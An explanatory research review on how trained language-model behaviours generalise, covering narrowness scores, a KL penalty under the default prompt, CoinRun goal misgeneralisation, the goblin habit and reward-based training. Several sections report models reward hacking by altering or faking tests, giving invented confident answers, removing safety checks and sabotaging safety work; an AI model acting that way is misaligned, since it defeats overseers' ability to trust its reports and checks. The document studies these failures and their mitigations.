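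Their 120 fine-tuned models started from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides mentioning goblins, the behaviours were shorter reasoning, *sycophancy* (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer) and *reward hacking*, which means meeting the measure of success without doing the intended task. To measure how closely a behaviour stayed tied to its training prompt, they calculated a *narrowness score*:

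narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly request the behaviour. In one case, Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so the score was 56.0 − 39.4 = 16.6 percentage points. A low score can mean either that the behaviour spread widely or that the model barely learned it, so interpreting the score requires both rates.

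Zhao and colleagues measured the distance between personas before fine-tuning. They ran 10,000 web texts through each model under each system prompt and averaged the activity in the model's middle layers. They then compared each average with the one for the model's default prompt, which has no added system instruction.

Training prompts further from the default tended to produce narrower behaviour. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. At face value, distance accounts for about half the variation in narrowness in Qwen and a third in Llama, though Zhao and colleagues accept that it can't predict exactly how far a behaviour will spread. They write in their abstract that similarity to the default went with narrowness, but their results show the reverse.

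They also looked for the parts of the prompt that the learned behaviour depends on, by replacing the fine-tuned model's internal activity at particular words with the original model's. In models with narrow behaviour, replacing the activity at the system prompt removed more of the behaviour, while in models with broad behaviour, the marker that opens the assistant's turn mattered more. That marker appears in every conversation, so a behaviour that depends on it can easily appear in every context.

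A behaviour's spread may also depend on which layers of the network fine-tuning changes. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the spread between subjects with a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 16%, 50% and 84% become about −1, 0 and 1. The slope, β, describes how much unsafe behaviour on another subject increases as unsafe behaviour on the training subject increases. For example, if α is −1 and β is 0.5, an increase from 50% to 84% on medicine would go with an increase from 16% to 31% on the other subject.

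For medical and do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Training the last layers gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects they tested with unsafe advice. Changing the weight penalty or the LoRA settings made much less difference. But sycophantic behaviour spread just as easily when they trained the last layers as when they trained the first, so training only the last layers does not keep every behaviour tied to its context.

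### Moving a role closer to the default

To test whether distance from the default persona causes narrowness or is only correlated with it, Zhao and colleagues also tried to change the distance. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on a behaviour without a system prompt, then continued training with one. When both stages taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 after the later stage alone. This is unsurprising, because the first stage had already taught the model to mention goblins without a special prompt.

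Two-stage training is more informative when the stages teach different behaviours. Training a model to mention goblins without a system prompt made the sycophancy it learned later less narrow, reducing narrowness from 20.7 to 7.4 points. The goblin training also moved the later training prompts closer to the default persona.

In another experiment, the researchers first trained the model under a "playful mentor" prompt to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would by default, instead of teaching it an unusual behaviour. This reduced the distance between its behaviour under the prompt and its default behaviour from 0.0221 to 0.0014. They then taught the model the target behaviours under the same prompt.

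| First stage of training | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor made to respond like the default | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor made to respond like a competitor | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| An unrelated persona made to respond like another | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Aligning the mentor with the default made all three behaviours less narrow under each of the three training prompts, nine comparisons in total. These experiments support the theory better than the original correlation does, but they don't completely isolate the effect of distance. In the last row, the narrowness of sycophancy fell by 9.1 points even though the mentor's distance hardly changed. Goblin mentions stayed quite narrow even after the distance had almost disappeared.

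### Protecting the default persona

If behaviour spreads by changing the default persona, a developer could try to keep that persona fixed during training. Zhao and colleagues do this with a *KL penalty*, an extra loss term that charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from the original model's. They apply it only under the default prompt:

L = task loss under the training prompt + average of D_KL(original ‖ current) under the default prompt

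D_KL is zero when the two models give every next word the same probabilities. In a simplified case with only two outcomes, suppose the original model would mention a goblin 1% of the time and the current model would do so 40% of the time. The penalty is then

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.40) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.60) ≈ 0.46.

The penalty for mentioning goblins under the default prompt is therefore substantial, while the task loss still rewards them under the training prompt.

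With this penalty, the Qwen model trained under "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 61.0% of answers under that prompt and 4.5% under others. The gap between these rates, its narrowness, rose from 16.6 to 56.5 points. Reward hacking changed even more, rising from 69.0% to 74.2% under the training prompt and falling from 69.5% to 10.7% under others. Llama showed the same pattern.

The researchers got similar results by mixing in contrasting examples, which were answers that the original model had given under the default prompt. The penalty provides the same kind of information because it makes the loss depend on what the model does outside the training context. The penalty also reduced the behaviour under prompts that neither it nor the training data had included.

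But confining a behaviour doesn't remove it. These models still misbehaved in most of their answers when the training prompt was present. That is useful only if a developer wants the behaviour under that prompt.

### The same penalty in reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues also tested their penalty in reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-4B and programming problems scored by a faulty automatic grader. The model could earn full reward either by solving the problem or by writing its own test function that always passed.

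They trained most of the models with a system prompt describing an expert programmer. For inoculation prompting, they used a prompt that explained the loophole and told the model to exploit it. They then tested all the models under several prompts, including one that forbade reward hacking.

| Training method | Hacking with the programmer prompt | Hacking when forbidden | Correct solutions with the programmer prompt |
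| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 49.8% | 53.6% | 45.4% |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 0.0% | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| KL penalty under the default prompt | 0.2% | 0.0% | 44.2% |

After standard reinforcement learning, a direct instruction not to hack had no visible effect. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, stopped the hacking but also prevented most of the improvement in solving problems. Applying the penalty under the default prompt stopped the hacking and kept most of the improvement.

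The difference in hacking is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. Each result averages three training runs tested on 150 problems, so the choice of problems alone gives a score of 45% a standard error of about four percentage points. The experiment also used only one small model and one loophole.

Unlike fine-tuning on examples, the penalty removed the behaviour even under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the loophole, so training had fewer chances to reward it. With a very weak penalty, some hacking remained when the system prompt explicitly encouraged it.

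Inoculation prompting performed poorly here, and its results varied widely between runs. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic researchers had earlier reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their own reinforcement learning. That figure concerns the spread to other kinds of misbehaviour, whereas the table shows the hacking itself. The Anthropic tests also left out the training prompt, so they could not show whether the prompt had become a cue.

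### Why only some constant cues contain behaviour

Zhao and colleagues trained some models with "You are a helpful assistant" in every prompt, yet the behaviour spread almost everywhere. Saxena also used the same formatting instruction in every training prompt, but almost all the misalignment from medical data appeared only when that instruction was present. One likely reason for the difference is that the assistant prompt describes what a chat model does anyway, so training under it changes the default persona. An unusual instruction gives the model something specific to tie the behaviour to.

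However, an unusual cue can still have little effect. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, each with the same odd line in the system prompt.

| Line in every training prompt | Misaligned with the line | Misaligned under other prompts | Other prompts, with the KL penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A six-digit session number | 57.1% | 48.8% | 3.3% |
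| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% | 4.6% |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% | 2.1% |
| The role of an artificial being made by alchemy | 67.0% | 27.7% | 2.4% |

A learner that assumed strong sampling would have tied the misbehaviour to the session number, but the model mostly did not. A person might not either, because there is no obvious reason for financial advice to depend on a session number. A strange role is a more plausible reason to behave differently, and it contained the behaviour best of the four.

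The subject of the training data explains some of the apparent conflict with Saxena's results. Saxena's Llama model also showed poor containment when trained on risky financial advice. Its misalignment rates with and without the formatting instruction differed by only 7.5 percentage points, close to the 8.2-point gap for the session number. Saxena found near-perfect containment in medicine, which Zhao and colleagues did not test.

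Saxena's cue may also have been stronger because it changed the answers as well as the prompts. Every harmful answer in training began with an opening tag, so a model that answers without tags is in a situation that training never directly affected. A session number does not change how the answer looks. Training with the formatting instruction but without tags in the answers would show how much the tags matter.

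Contrasting examples seem to tie behaviour to a context more reliably than a constant cue does. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a meaningless string in every example, and the model still became broadly misaligned when the string was absent. In a separate experiment, they put such a string in 6,000 insecure-code examples and added 6,000 secure ones without it. That model gave misaligned answers when the string was present and aligned answers when it was absent. The comparison isn't exact, because the string was in the system prompt in one experiment and in the user's message in the other. But only training on the dataset with secure code penalised a model for misbehaving without the string.

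## How ambiguous rewards generalise

In most of the experiments so far, developers gave the model the answers to learn. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the developer only scores them. A score carries less information than an example, so more rules can fit it equally well.

### What a reward can correct

Suppose a model must name a number that a program accepts. It earns one point for an accepted number and none otherwise. If the program accepts all even numbers, a model that names only powers of two earns the point every time, and so does a model that names even numbers at random. The reward therefore provides no signal to change either model's behaviour.

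If the program accepts only powers of two, the model that names random even numbers earns the point 12% of the time, and training pushes it towards the numbers that scored. Rewards can therefore correct a model that guesses too broadly, but not one that guesses too narrowly, because that model never tries the other numbers the program accepts. Positive examples, by contrast, can correct a model that guesses too narrowly but not one that guesses too broadly.

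Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compare this with fine-tuning on examples, whose loss is the average of −log π(y | x) over the dataset's answers. Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. Reinforcement learning minimises

L = −E[A(x, y) × log π(y | x)], where the answers y come from the model itself.

A is the *advantage*, which compares the reward for an answer with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. If all the model's answers to a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

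The loss on training answers depends on how many other answers the model might have given, but a reward depends only on whether an answer passes. The size principle, which favours narrower rules because they make the examples more likely, therefore doesn't apply, just as it doesn't under weak sampling.

Several different answers can earn the full reward, and the starting model then has a large influence on which of them survive. In one of Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, a small network had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the starting network gives "4" a probability of 60%, "8" 15%, "2" 5% and the odd digits 20% between them (invented numbers). Throwing out the odd digits and rescaling the rest gives 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%. The network now always earns the reward, and "4" is still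 four times as probable as "8". In symbols, the new probabilities are

q(y) = p(y) / P(reward) for each rewarded answer y, and 0 for the others,

where p is the starting model and P(reward) is the chance that one of its answers earns the reward. This is Bayes' rule with the starting model as the prior and a likelihood of 1 for every answer that passes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that q is the closest distribution to p, measured by KL divergence, that always earns the reward. They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the closest fully rewarded policy that the model can represent. Fine-tuning has no such tendency, since a dataset could label every even image "0" and pull the network a long way from where it started.

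In their experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept nearly all its performance on unrelated benchmarks when it learned new tasks by reinforcement learning, but lost much of it when it learned them from examples. The loss grew with the KL divergence on the new task, which accounted for 96% of the variation in the digit experiments and 71% in the language model experiments. Rewards aren't necessary for this advantage, since fine-tuning on digit labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting network's own answers preserved even more performance than reinforcement learning did.

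The theorem concerns only answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't show that rewarded behaviour stays narrow. Neither the reward nor this distance covers answers to other prompts.

### The coin at the end of the level

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. An agent starts on the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and going to the right earned the same reward in every level.

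When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

An agent that only runs right will still collect some coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on their behaviour.

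Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. Training did not have to include every coin position the agent would later meet. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

The 2% result is surprising given how little reward was at stake. When 2% of levels have a moved coin, an agent that always runs right, and picks up about half the moved coins in passing, loses only about 1% of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the situations that distinguish the goals are rare enough, because pursuing the wrong goal is then nearly optimal. It proposes minimising the worst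 *regret*, the largest shortfall from the best possible result in any situation, so that a level in which the agent misses the coin counts in full even if such levels are rare.

How much contrast is enough depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in a maze. At first the cheese was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. When they let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around the corner, the agent still relied partly on location, and kept doing so until the region was quite large.

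The same rewards taught two parts of the CoinRun agents different wrong goals. Each agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic gave its highest values to places beside the wall at the end of the level, with or without a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 episodes in which it got there. The actor had learned to go right rather than to reach the wall that the critic valued.

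The reward in CoinRun is clearly ambiguous, but neither reading of it is broader than the other. Once the coin has moved, "get the coin" and "go to the right" each require moves that the other doesn't. The same is true of another maze experiment, in which an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, which shows that it preferred colour to shape.

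Broad generalisation requires a reward that applies in one context and behaviour that also appears in other contexts, where it was not rewarded. There are several possible examples in language models.

### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched and rose again with GPT-5.4. Users could choose among several personalities at the time, and the mentions were concentrated in "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses.

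OpenAI compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. This percentage does not measure how much higher the scores were, but even a slight advantage can add up over many training updates.

The developers wanted playfulness rather than goblins, but the reward happened to give goblin metaphors high scores, so part of the problem was the reward itself. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was correct, and the agent scored badly once the coin moved.

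The Nerdy reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it left open where the habit should apply. A model would earn the same reward whether it mentioned goblins only under that prompt or all the time. During training, goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

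A behaviour can increase by the same proportion in two contexts and still be much more common in one of them. To use invented numbers, mentions of creatures could rise from 2% to 4% of responses under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.03% to 0.06% elsewhere, doubling in both cases. This would happen if training added the same amount to the log-probability of creature words in every context, since that multiplies the probability of a rare word by the same factor everywhere. The learned change would then be completely general, but the behaviour would still be concentrated where it was already common. It would therefore still count as quite narrow on the narrowness score that Zhao and colleagues use, which subtracts one rate from the other.

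OpenAI also describes a second way the goblins can spread. Developers often reuse a model's outputs as examples for later fine-tuning. If the rewarded outputs mention goblins, the next round of training directly teaches the model to mention them. The model then does so more often, and those outputs can also enter the training data. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

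This second route need not involve any broad reading. If the reused examples lack the Nerdy prompt, they show the model mentioning goblins in ordinary conversation, and a model that picks up this habit has learned what the examples contain. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never launched it with the Nerdy personality. That increase is poor evidence of transfer, because its training data already contained the habit. GPT-5.5 had also started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have contributed.

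The parallel rise during training is better evidence, though OpenAI reports no comparison run without the Nerdy reward. The fall in goblin mentions after the company retired the personality in March is weak evidence. The personality produced two thirds of those mentions, so removing it would reduce the total even if the model had not changed.

### Rewards for bad advice

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI tested more directly whether harmful behaviour transfers. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in a single area, such as law or car maintenance. For comparison, they also trained with a grader that rewarded accurate answers. For many of these areas, models trained to give inaccurate answers became increasingly misaligned on unrelated questions.

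This rules out one explanation for emergent misalignment after fine-tuning, which is that the wording of the bad answers carried traces of a malicious character. Another model had usually written those answers under instructions to be wrong, but here the model received only a score. The researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it, which fits the persona explanations of emergent misalignment.

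The effect of rewards also depended on the starting model. A version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version, whereas fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad answers had shown no such gap between versions with and without safety training. One would expect a gap with rewards if they mainly reweight answers the model already gives, because a model that sometimes gives malicious answers has more of them for training to reward.

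This is a fairly clear case of broad generalisation, because giving bad advice only on law would have earned the same reward. The size of the effect is harder to judge, because the models also became less coherent as training went on, and the researchers had to pick checkpoints from before the models became too incoherent.

### Rewards for exploiting a loophole

Few developers would reward bad legal advice on purpose, but many use automatic tests that a model can cheat. In another experiment in the same paper, a model from the o3-mini family was trained on programming tasks with a grader that did not detect when the model altered the tests. By the end of training, the model cheated about 80% of the time. A copy trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader almost never cheated.

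Both copies scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, which is based on malicious or illegal suggestions in answers to 44 questions. In more specific tests, the cheating copy behaved worse. It was more likely to give confident answers to questions that needed tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of another objective. On the tool questions, deception rose in the cheating copy and fell in the strictly graded one, so part of the gap between them comes from what strict grading taught.

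Cheating on tests had generalised, but mainly to other ways of appearing to succeed. A rule such as "do whatever gets the result accepted" would cover both the altered tests and the invented answers. It is broader than "alter the tests" and much narrower than "harm people".

In a related study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models factual knowledge about reward hacks and then trained them by reinforcement learning on tasks with exploitable rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that the models reliably learned to exploit the rewards and, at about the same point in training, began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work.

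The timing suggests that the exploits caused the wider misbehaviour, since a side effect of training in general would have no reason to appear at that moment. It can't exclude some third change that happened at the same time. Inoculation prompting gives stronger evidence, because in this study a version of it reduced the spread. If presenting the exploit differently changes how far the misbehaviour reaches, the reward alone did not determine the result. (The KL penalty that Zhao and colleagues tested acts earlier, by keeping the model from learning the exploit.)

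The two studies conflict less than the 0% suggests, because both found sabotage of oversight or safety work when they tested for it. The models in the second study had also learned about reward hacks beforehand. A model that has learned that an exploit is cheating may generalise differently from a reward for it than a model that just happens to find an action that scores. Similarly, wrong answers seem to do more damage when the model has already learned the right ones.

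### Rewards for good behaviour

If the effects of rewarding cheating can generalise, the effects of rewarding honesty might too. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2026. They chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations to test each trait in 12 fields, from medicine to creative writing. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks about a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier but the user can't find. A good response withdraws the claim and doesn't invent a new source.

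These conversations made up 5% of the training data for one model, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture for reinforcement learning. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. The first model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health advice, and its scores were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It was statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

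The training data covered 12 fields, so some of this improvement may come from direct practice. The beneficial-trait conversations used to train a second model were therefore all about health. This model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The table shows four of the tests outside health, where higher scores are better.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
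| --- | --- | --- |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Not deceiving in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Alignment questions | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The coding result is the most striking, because the health conversations did not reward the model for leaving software tests unchanged. A model that was honest only about health would have earned the same reward in those conversations, so this looks like broad generalisation.

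The good behaviour spread beyond health even though standard data made up 95% of the training. In the fine-tuning experiments with insecure code, by contrast, ordinary conversations helped to confine the misbehaviour. This may be because helpful answers contradict the rule "always misbehave", while standard tasks seldom contradict "always be honest".

Another control shows that the reward mattered, not just the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on the same multi-field conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven.

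Greater caution explains some of the improvement. The multi-field model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. When the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the multi-field model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits themselves, which raises that average. The gain averages 0.20 on those seven tests and 0.06 on the other 13. It almost disappears on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning. These figures leave out all refusals, including those that were the right response, so they may understate the benefit. On impossible coding tasks, the gain is still 0.22 with refusals left out, and the model refused less often after training.

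The model may also have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT traffic, which should make them harder to recognise. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but by an average of only 3.6 points.

The rewarded behaviour was also harder to remove. Prompting the models to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, but it lowered the trained model's score only from 0.455 to 0.336. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the trained model's score for general misalignment by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect, so the second comparison can't show that the beneficial traits made the difference.

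Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many kinds of aligned behaviour depend on a few underlying traits, which would explain why rewarding behaviour in one field affects behaviour in others. Their survey of 13 OpenAI models gives this limited support. Across 33 alignment tests, a model that did well on one test tended to do only slightly better on another, with an average correlation of 0.107. The correlation is larger than expected by chance, but far too small for a single trait to underlie all the tests. An honest answer about a medical trial and an honest attempt at a coding task may well draw on the same trait, while other kinds of good behaviour depend on something else.
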